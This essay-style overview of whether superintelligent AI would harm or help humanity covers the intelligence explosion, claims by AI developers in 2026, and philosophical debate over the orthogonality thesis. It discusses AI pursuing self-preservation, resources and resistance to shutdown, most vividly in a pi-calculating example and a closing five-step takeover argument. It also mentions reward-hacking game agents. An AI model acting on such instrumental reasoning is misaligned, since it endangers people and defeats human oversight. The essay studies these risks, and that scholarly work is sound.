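# Whether superintelligent AI would harm or help humanity, and whether it could lead people to reform their values

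## What a superintelligence would be and what is in dispute

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers disagree about how it would affect humanity. Some expect it to kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Others expect it to cure diseases, end scarcity and do centuries of science in years. A less familiar argument is that its arrival would show people how badly they had set their priorities, and so push them to reform their values.

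The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which applies the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". A chess engine does not qualify, because chess is only one domain. Artificial general intelligence, the common name for a system that roughly matches people in all domains, does not qualify either. Bostrom described several forms a superintelligence could take. It might work much as a human mind does but vastly faster, consist of a great many lesser minds working well together, or think qualitatively better, as a person thinks better than a chimpanzee.

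In a 1998 essay, Bostrom included "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence would outdo people. His 2014 definition has no such list. If wisdom is part of the definition, a brilliant machine with monstrous aims may not count as a superintelligence, and the definition partly settles the dispute. Defining superintelligence by cognitive performance leaves its aims open.

The definition of superintelligence also depends on which humans the AI must outperform. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set a high standard in an April 2026 policy report. According to Tiwari (2026), in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*, it meant systems that outperform the smartest people even when those people use AI. On that reading, the standard rises as AI tools improve.

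In late 2026, the word is used more loosely in American politics. President Donald Trump says "super intelligence" where others say AI, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, said that a technology executive's warning about superintelligence did not use the word in Trump's way. Elon Musk, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), credited "super intelligence" with a proof that a mathematician had produced using an existing model. Companies also use the word loosely. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* criticises Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for a manifesto on "personal superintelligence" that seemed to miss the accepted meaning. A politician's promise about "super intelligence" may therefore be about chatbots that are already on sale.

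### The intelligence explosion

The idea that such a machine might arrive suddenly goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote him sometimes leave out that condition.

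Good called the explosion unquestionable, but his argument needs a further premise. That a machine can design a better successor does not show that the improvements come quickly, or that they don't shrink with each round. Bostrom put the missing term into an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of each further gain. Suppose the system does most of the design work itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. If recalcitrance is constant, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.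 Which case holds is an empirical question about AI research.

### The terms of the debate

An agent's *final goals* are the things it pursues for their own sake, and its *instrumental goals* are the things it pursues because they help with something else. If a woman saves money so that she can spend her old age with her grandchildren, the savings are an instrumental goal and the time with them is a final one. A machine's goals are the outcomes its behaviour reliably tends towards, and having them need not involve feeling or consciousness.

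*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it affects or serves want it to pursue. Much of the difficulty arises because the people it serves may not be the people it affects. A sales program that obeys its owner's order to cheat customers is well aligned with the owner but badly aligned with the customers.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A terrible war does not count if the survivors could rebuild.

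*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. A realist can say that slavery was wrong even in a society where everyone approved of it. This view matters to the debate about superintelligence because, if there are moral truths, a very intelligent system might discover them and might then act on them. But according to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a smarter system would not necessarily be a better one.

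### Three questions that people run together

Much of the dispute about superintelligence comes from treating three questions as one: what a superintelligence would want, what it would be able to do, and how people would respond to it. Answering one does not settle the others. A machine with terrible goals would pose little danger if it had no means of acting on them, and a benevolent and hugely capable one might still help less than hoped if governments kept its medicines from the people who needed them.

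| What it would want | What it would be able to do | How people would respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to which human survival is irrelevant or an obstacle | Overcome any attempt to stop it | They notice too late, or cannot agree to act | Destruction |
| What people in general would want from it | Speed up medicine, energy and science | They share the gains and keep the power to correct it | Benefit |
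| To give honest answers, or simply to solve the problems people set it | Show how much suffering was avoidable all along | They change what they pursue and what they pay for | Value reform |
| What a small group of owners asks of it | Produce cures and weapons alike | Some people adapt and prosper while others lose their say | Mixture |

The outcomes can also overlap or follow one another. A society could cure most diseases without changing its values. It could also reform its values in a hurry after a near disaster.

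The column on human responses gets the least attention, and in November 2026 people inside the industry began to say so. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on November 30 that even "perfectly aligned AI", with goals as good as anyone could hope for, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In *AI #197*, published on December 3, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a wider debate about "handover", meaning that people surrender the future to AI systems, either deliberately or by drifting into it. Many participants oppose a handover, but many also see very strong pressure towards one, since people who decline to use a superior adviser may lose out to those who do.

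### How close developers say they are

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but several people at the leading companies say somebody may soon. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote "Superintelligence is arriving" in an essay on X on November 22, 2026, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length. He added that what humanity does over the next year would strongly affect the world it ends up with.

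Wang's reasoning begins in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. He argues that those problems require far more intellect than most engineers and business people use at work, so if models still fell short at ordinary jobs, they must have lacked something other than intelligence. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang thinks they lacked specialist knowledge, context and practical execution, and that two years of progress have brought large gains in these areas. Wang applies the same reasoning to AI research. AI has now helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the hardest problem in mathematics, and he calls AI research "much less intellectually demanding". He thinks the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He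 therefore expects models to automate AI research and improve themselves, which is Good's loop, and he finds it hard to imagine people controlling that loop if nothing constrains it.

The proof is sounder than some of the coverage suggested. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The locations of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had developed with the company's model, Claude. He had written it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check an argument step by step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two specialist organisations,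 the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, certified both the statement and the proof on November 21. Common Dreams still called the claim unverified when it later covered Wang's essay. The proof ran to 17 million lines, but Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

Two other claims from the same week should count as unverified. Alpöge also announced a proof of a generalized version of the hypothesis, but the joint statement certifies only the classical one. Mathematicians have raised questions about a separate proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a Stanford researcher who worked without AI, as The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes. The certified proof is correct, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Oxford mathematician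 James Maynard as saying that no human fully understands it yet.

Wang's premise about mathematics is therefore sound, but the step from there to "every field" is weaker. In mathematics a computer can check within hours whether a system has succeeded, and few other fields have anything like that. A drug trial takes as long as the disease takes to respond, however clever its designer, and an economist cannot rerun a recession. Wang's own list of remaining gaps includes experimentation, which is most of the work in much of science. By Alpöge's account, he also steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond what he could follow, so Claude did not work alone. There is also some evidence, though only from one heavy user's impression, that greater intelligence still does not always make a model more useful. Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT 6.2 Astra, smarter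 than earlier models but in many ways less useful.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, put the chance of a superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the current pace continues. He meant a system powerful enough to overthrow a government. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026) summarises the interview in Japanese, in which he was speaking for himself. He cited the hundreds of mathematical results that the newest models had produced in about a month. He also cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, probably because AI was helping with the research. METR based its estimate on Anthropic's internal data, not all of which it could publish. Both the mathematical results and METR's estimate,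 which concerns tasks with clearly gradable answers, come from the kind of work that present systems do best.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a slightly longer timeline in September. He expects recursive self-improvement in a few years, according to a paraphrase in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI could come as early as 2027, because AI's contribution to research may set off a runaway loop.

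Many people doubt that superintelligence is coming. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, sees "no risk superintelligence is coming" and thinks the danger lies with the people who control the software. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) compared those who predict superintelligence to promoters of fusion power, who always say utopia is one round of investment away. He also called the models "bad at math", a criticism that was out of date within a year. His other objection has held up better. It is unclear how anyone would measure a superintelligence, and therefore how anyone would know that one had arrived.

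OpenAI's statement of November 30, which is newer than Wang's essay, goes some way towards an answer. Altman and Brockman propose that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and that they track progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that in fact came next, then over *N* such pieces

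perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations, and a lower score is better. Perplexity can be used to compare models, at least when they predict the same text divided in the same way. It does not show when a model surpasses the best surgeon or diplomat, which is the threshold in Bostrom's definition. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty for a laboratory that breaks the rules.

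Altman and Brockman were more reserved than Wang about timing. They wrote of "looking ahead" to superintelligence, and in a companion post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said that society would "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. All of these men have a stake in the matter. Claiming to be close to superintelligence attracts investors, although it also invites regulation, and both Wang and Altman combined their claims with a call for restraint. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang's call gave no sign that Meta itself would slow down.

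### Arguing about a thing that does not exist

No superintelligence exists to examine, so every argument about one extrapolates from something else. I. J. Good reasoned from theory, as do writers who ask what any agent with goals would find useful. Such arguments can be valid without describing any machine that people will build. Other writers reason from human beings, the most intelligent of whom are sometimes very moral and sometimes not. But evolution and upbringing shaped human motives, and engineers make AI systems by a very different process. Still others reason from existing AI systems, including their misbehaviour in tests. This is the most direct evidence available, but these systems are weaker than a superintelligence, and AI systems may change in character as they become more capable.

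Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk critical of Bostrom's book, describes a case in which people settled a question of this kind in advance. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, with a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. No one has comparable laws for minds. Bostrom's equation has the form needed for such a calculation, but nobody can yet say what recalcitrance will be for a system smarter than its designers.

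## Whether greater intelligence brings better values

If intelligence alone made a superintelligence good, its makers would not have to worry about what it wanted. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe a similar unspoken assumption that AI systems become safer and more moral as they perform better. Philosophers who have examined the assumption disagree about what "intelligence" covers and whether knowing that something is right is enough to make an agent do it.

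### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claimed that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles, or orthogonal, to each other. On this view, an AI could be far cleverer than any human being and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with goals like these than one with anything like human values.

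Such an agent sounds absurd, Bostrom argued, because we judge minds by the human beings we know, and the differences between them look enormous to us. His example was the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably have some motives we recognise, since it would have evolved, and evolved creatures tend to care about food, injury and offspring. An AI need not care about any of these.

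By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. In that sense the thesis fits the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and U(*o*) is how well the outcome satisfies the agent's final goals. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and considers more actions, but the formula works equally well for any U, whether it counts paperclips or healthy children. There are a few limits on which goals can go with which levels of intelligence. A very stupid system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

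Intelligence would constrain an agent's goals, though, if an intelligent agent were bound to discover that cruelty is wrong and that belief alone were enough to stop it being cruel. The philosopher David Hume denied that a belief could do this. He thought a belief about what is good moves only those who have a suitable desire, such as the desire to do good. Bostrom welcomed Hume's support but claimed not to need it. He argued that even if moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent could want paperclips strongly enough to override them, or be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those particular beliefs. It might also be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires, and still steer the world very effectively towards some outcome.

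Bostrom similarly argued that an agent with irrational goals could still be powerful. He used an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony next Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning gives an agent its power over the world.

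In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version of the thesis. He set aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle, and claimed only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. He argued that anyone who denies this must believe that, for some goal such as calculating pi, no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world, however it came about. A human society would then fail to build one even with a million years and huge resources, and neither training nor evolution could ever produce one. Armstrong thought these were extraordinarily strong claims.

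He added that the denier must think that even a highly motivated society could not achieve G. This point is weaker. A society could devote itself to calculating pi if someone threatened to destroy it otherwise, but its members would be calculating in order to survive, so pi would be only an instrumental goal. The example shows that intelligence can serve any goal, but not quite that an intelligent agent can have any goal as its final one.

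Armstrong conceded that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines that people could build, though he thought they made it more likely. For those machines he defended the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals very little. The range of human goals, which includes those of saints and serial killers, supports this claim. He thought that people who can build a human-level AI could build one with any goal that a human being has ever had.

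### Arguments for convergence

The convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents tend towards good, or at least similar, values. Its defenders believe it for quite different reasons.

Some think that intelligence helps an agent find the truth, including moral truth. The argument requires that moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that an agent that knows them will act on them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. The link between moral judgement and motivation is called moral internalism. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they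 can be true, accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. So at most 41% can hold both views. If the views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

Others have tried to derive morality from agency itself. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued that consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. Christine Korsgaard has defended a similar idea that goes back to Kant. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, recalls Allan Gibbard's reply to her that it seems possible to be a perfectly consistent Caligula who tries to fill the world with suffering.

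In an October 2026 essay for Arab News, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh suggested that violence, control and cruelty may be inefficient, and that a mind far beyond ours might discover that cooperation produces better results overall. He also took the catastrophic risks seriously. His argument requires that a superintelligence would find the best strategy for its goals and that this strategy would be peaceful. The first assumption is nearly true by definition, but the second is much harder to show, because a strategy is efficient or inefficient only for a particular purpose. War is a wasteful way for two equally strong neighbours to settle a border, but force might not be wasteful for an agent that nobody could resist. Rafizadeh also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has suggested that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI, which would hardly be necessary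 if kindness came with intelligence.

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, David Pearce imagines a superintelligence with a far stronger form of mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own bodies when they watch someone touch another person. This superintelligence would understand every creature's feelings better than the creature does. Pearce argues that nobody can wantonly hurt others while feeling their pain as his own. On this view, a sociopath who knows that his victim suffers but doesn't care has made an intellectual mistake, because he has failed to grasp what the suffering is like. The argument has three premises: a complete intellect must represent experiences as well as the outward facts about them, representing pain fully means feeling it, and feeling it means wanting it to stop.

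Pearce concedes that an AI without feelings could fill the world with bliss or misery without any insight into what it was doing. In a comment on the article, G Gordon Worley III objected that people understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, and that a superintelligence might not work that way. The respondent granted that an unfeeling AI could still take over the world. Pearce's argument, if sound, therefore covers only machines that feel. It leaves out unfeeling machines that Bostrom would count as superintelligent, since he defines superintelligence by cognitive performance.

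### An agent that must work out its own goals

Petersen's argument is the most elaborate of these, and he builds it from premises that Bostrom accepts. Even "maximise paperclips" is a vague instruction. It leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts if it could never hold anything we would call paper, and whether a clip counts if nobody is left to use it. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so an AI with a goal of any complexity has to learn what its goal is. But learning requires a standard of correctness. If the AI corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. Without one, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing.

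Petersen finds a way out of this dilemma in coherence. An agent can fill in a vague goal by making its beliefs and aims fit together as well as possible, without treating any of them as beyond question. His model is a design by Daniel Dewey, which Bostrom favoured, for an agent that is unsure which utility function is the right one. It averages over the candidates, so that the U in the formula above becomes

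U(*o*) = Σ P(*Uᵢ* is right | *o*) × *Uᵢ*(*o*)

where each *Uᵢ* is one candidate for the goal. The agent uses what it learns about the world to work out its goal, and uses its provisional goal to decide what is worth learning. Nobody knows how to specify what "right" means here in enough detail, as Petersen admits.

Petersen then brings in other agents. The philosopher Sharon Street adapts Parfit's Tuesday case by imagining a woman, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one. Petersen argues that a single agent has to plan in cooperation with its later selves. But software can copy and split itself, so an AI's later selves are not sharply distinct from its descendants, and a shared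 purpose is what unites them. The AI is also a descendant of earlier agents, including its human designers, who had their own purposes in building it. An AI that is still working out its goal will have to make sense of all these purposes together, and Petersen thinks it plausible that reasoning coherently over everyone's goals simply is ethical reasoning.

The step back to the designers' intentions is the hardest to accept. Knowing why someone made you does not make their purpose yours. A daughter may know that her parents had her so that someone would inherit the farm, and still become a dentist. Petersen's AI differs from the daughter because it starts out unsure of its goal and treats its makers' intentions as evidence of what that goal is. But someone has to build it to be unsure in that way. Developers mostly train AI systems by adjusting them from outside until they behave as intended,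 and a system can acquire a goal through this process without ever reasoning about it.

Petersen also allows an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and if that goal were enough to drive a superintelligence, his argument would not show that people were safe from it. The argument also needs all of its steps to be true. If six independent steps were each 82% likely, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 30%. Petersen does not do that calculation, but he also gives a chance of about 30% that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

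### Whether benevolence would pay

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways greater intelligence could lead to kinder behaviour. An AI might treat people well because it gains by doing so, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely to work unless people deliberately design the AI for them.

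Lincoln Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) describes a talk in which Joshua Fox answered an idea close to Rafizadeh's, that an AI would gain by being kind. Fox argued that this kind of benevolence depends on other people's power to monitor, punish and reward, and that people may have no such power over a superintelligence. His example was our treatment of animals, particularly horses. An owner who feeds a horse only because it pulls his cart has no reason to keep feeding it once he has bought a truck. Cannon objects that the animal rights movement is gaining influence, although horses have not become any better at rewarding people. That is true, but the movement's supporters act because they already care about animals, not for gain. An AI without any such concern would have no reason to join them.

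A lasting disposition to behave well is a more interesting possibility, because it would continue after the AI stopped needing anyone. Bostrom describes how one might arise. If others can inspect an agent's goals and will not deal with an agent they can't trust, the agent may benefit from making promise-keeping one of its final goals. It will then keep its word even when it could gain by breaking it. But people would have to be able to read the AI's goals and have something it wanted, and both conditions seem most likely to hold while the AI is fairly weak. The AI would also need to change only as much as the bargain required, so it might honour one contract and be indifferent to everything else about the people it dealt with.

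In Cannon's account, Fox argued that neither simple nor complicated goals lead an AI by default to value human welfare for its own sake. An AI with a simple goal may use up the things that people value. Complicated goals vary enormously, and people can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so most such goals would leave no room for us. Cannon agrees that designers shouldn't count on benevolence appearing by itself, but he wonders whether some of these agents would defeat themselves. An AI whose goal is to win at chess, for example, might be unable to do so if it destroyed everything that makes chess possible. This objection doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is to calculate pi, since that requires no opponent.

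### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) attacked the argument for AI risk on different grounds. They reconstructed it as having two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, an AI would escape human control because it had general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it. The second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Their example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Fox and Shulman used. AIXI maximises whatever reward it starts with and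 cannot revise it.

Müller and Cannon then tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, but argued that neither meaning works. People can use general intelligence to reflect on their goals and revise them, so something with much more of it should be able to do so too. Instrumental intelligence alone would not make a machine dangerous. A chess program chooses excellent moves but has no information about the room it is in. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and recognise, for example, that somebody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who may see that it is better to lose a battle in order to win the war. Their argument suggests that a machine able to widen its view as a general does would also question whether its goals were good.

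Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a much improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they apparently suppose that it could not realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

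Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can consider any thought that a person can, but it may not accept it as true. More intelligence can make an agent less likely to accept a claim, such as the claim that the moon is green cheese. If "better" means "better by my goals", and the program's only goal is to win at Go, then it is false that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal. If "better" means something else, such as causing less suffering, the program can agree that keeping the promise is better and break it anyway.

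Häggström treats the revision of goals in the same way. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its current goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser, threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the captive adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it complies. The captive changes its goal for the sake of paperclips, without having learned anything about ethics.

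Häggström is more convincing on the main point. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary has a fairly clear basis, since the thought that someone might turn the program off changes its estimate of how many games it will win, while the thought that promises matter does not. But he admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed goal like paperclips, which a believer in the Tall Order would deny. Müller and Cannon say that they could well be wrong. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage, even if it would not count as general superintelligence.

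### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

These disputes often return to the difference between knowing that an act is right and being motivated to do it, which is the main subject of Dung's 2024 paper in *Analysis*. Dung considers the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If Railton is right, it might be hard to remove the moral sense from a highly intelligent system without damaging the rest of it. Dung grants that a superintelligence would be better than anyone at moral reasoning. But the orthogonality thesis concerns what an agent wants, and an agent that reliably reaches correct moral conclusions may not care about them.

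Internalism links moral judgement to motivation, but it can't be used to predict what a superintelligent machine will do, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. On a strong version, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. The usual objection is that there seem to be amoralists, such as a psychopath who gives other people sound ethical advice and is unmoved by it himself. Strong internalists usually accept that there can be such people, but deny that they make genuine moral judgements when they use words like "wrong". These internalists would have to say the same of a machine that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung remarks is not comforting. Many internalists hold a weaker view anyway, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or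 practically rational, and other motives can outweigh them.

Suppose an AI knows every moral truth, assuming there are any, but its only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It will calculate 10¹⁵ digits with the power it has, or twice as many if it also takes the electricity that keeps a hospital running. It can explain, correctly and in full, why taking the electricity would be wrong. That would not stop it, because only digits count toward its goal. Its moral knowledge is still useful for predicting that people will be outraged and may cut its cables. If they did so immediately, it would calculate no digits, so it will spare the hospital if it thinks the chance of that is more than one half, but only until it can defend the cables.

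A defender of convergence could deny that this AI knows that taking the power is wrong. But then moral knowledge requires more than intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and the AI can plan just as well without it. The defender could instead say that moral knowledge always brings some motive with it, but intelligence doesn't guarantee that this motive would outweigh the AI's desire for digits. If the definition of superintelligence includes wisdom, the pi calculator may not qualify, but it would still take the hospital's power.

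Petersen's argument does not rule out this AI either, because mathematicians have defined pi exactly and there is nothing left to interpret. He does say that he is inclined to doubt whether a superintelligence could have such a simple goal. If he is right, that would be a real answer of the kind Dung asks for. Dung thinks that undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that an agent must have certain final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. Railton's hypothesis might grow into an argument of that kind, though an agent could learn to recognise what is cruel without learning to avoid it.

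*Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* raises the possibility that a superintelligence would adopt conflicting goals as it reasoned about morality and become unable to act.

### What kind and clever people show

Rafizadeh also appeals to experience, writing that the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest and most peaceful. But he adds that he isn't using the traditional definition of intelligence. If his definition already includes an aversion to causing suffering, then the people he counts as intelligent will be kind by definition, whether or not people who do well at physics are kind.

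The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers better evidence. He observed that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, as Dung reports in a summary of Dung's own paper for general readers. Most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria, and Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. But many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish, and the regime began dismissing Jewish professors in 1933. They did not need unusual moral insight to see that the regime was their enemy. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics who was an ardent Nazi; Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist who directed lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army; and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post. Neither set of examples can establish a correlation between intelligence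 and good values, since anyone can pick names that support their view.

If careful studies found that more intelligent people were kinder on average, the correlation would show what intelligence does in minds that already have some sympathy, since nearly all people inherit some capacity for it and grow up depending on others. Intelligence helps such people see whom their actions hurt and what would help them. A clever father may look after his child better than a dull one because he notices more of what the child needs, but his cleverness isn't why he loves the child. Psychopaths are the closest human examples of minds without sympathy, and the evidence about them is mixed. Railton points to their cognitive deficits, while Pearce admits that some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests.

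Rafizadeh's point about evolution causes a problem for him here. He says an AI need not inherit the human drive to dominate, because it did not evolve amid scarcity and tribal conflict. But sympathy also evolved, so by the same reasoning an AI need not inherit that either.

People sometimes change what they live for. Petersen gives the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value warmth and good cheer over money. Dung has two answers. Human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Or people may be able to reason their way to new final goals while AI systems can't, because the two acquire their goals so differently. Scrooge, at least, had been fond of people when he was young, and the ghosts revived that affection. It is unclear what a similar experience could revive in a machine that had never been fond of people.

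### What is possible and what training will produce

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal is easy, and it doesn't imply that bad goals are likely either. A blogger at Econlib (2016) complained that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry about AI, since no creature, including humans, is automatically nice. The complaint is fair if the thesis is the only reason given for worry. An argument that AI is dangerous also needs premises about which goals developers are likely to end up giving it and what a machine with those goals could do. Fox's point that most complicated goals leave no room for people doesn't establish which goals are likely, because nobody will choose an AI's goals at random. Armstrong expects designers to aim for a narrow set of goals, and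 he treats the thesis mainly as a warning to them that high intelligence won't ensure that an AI has those goals.

Dung finds some evidence in reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a reward function and the system learns to earn as much reward as possible. A system can learn to do very well on almost any reward function if the rewards aren't too rare. Systems that play video games often become extremely good at something pointless, because they find an exploit that earns points without playing the game as intended. Some go round in circles indefinitely to collect points. But video games are narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle the whole range of complex real-world tasks under any reward, or whether only some rewards, and so only some goals, would produce such wide competence. He is also unsure how far his reasoning extends to other training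 methods. The values that researchers have measured in language models are relevant to these questions, but not to what is possible in principle.

Häggström describes a possibility between orthogonality and convergence, which he credits to Armstrong. He treats an agent's final goal as a point that moves through the space of all possible goals as the agent develops. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and it always ends at the one true morality if the Tall Order is right. But there might instead be a moderate number of resting places, each of which draws in the goals that start near it. Developers would then have less choice over a superintelligence's goals than Bostrom supposed, but they would not have to get those goals exactly right, as long as the goals started close enough to a good resting place.

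## How a superintelligence could destroy humanity without malice

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would be disastrous does not suppose that it would be cruel. A machine that was indifferent to people and much more capable than they are would be enough. The argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards behaviour, so developers cannot be sure what goal a system has ended up with.
2. A capable agent with almost any open-ended goal has reason to acquire resources, keep running and stop others from interfering.
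3. People stand in its way, because they use resources and can switch it off.
4. A superintelligence would be able to overcome them.
5. People would then lose their lives or their control of the future.

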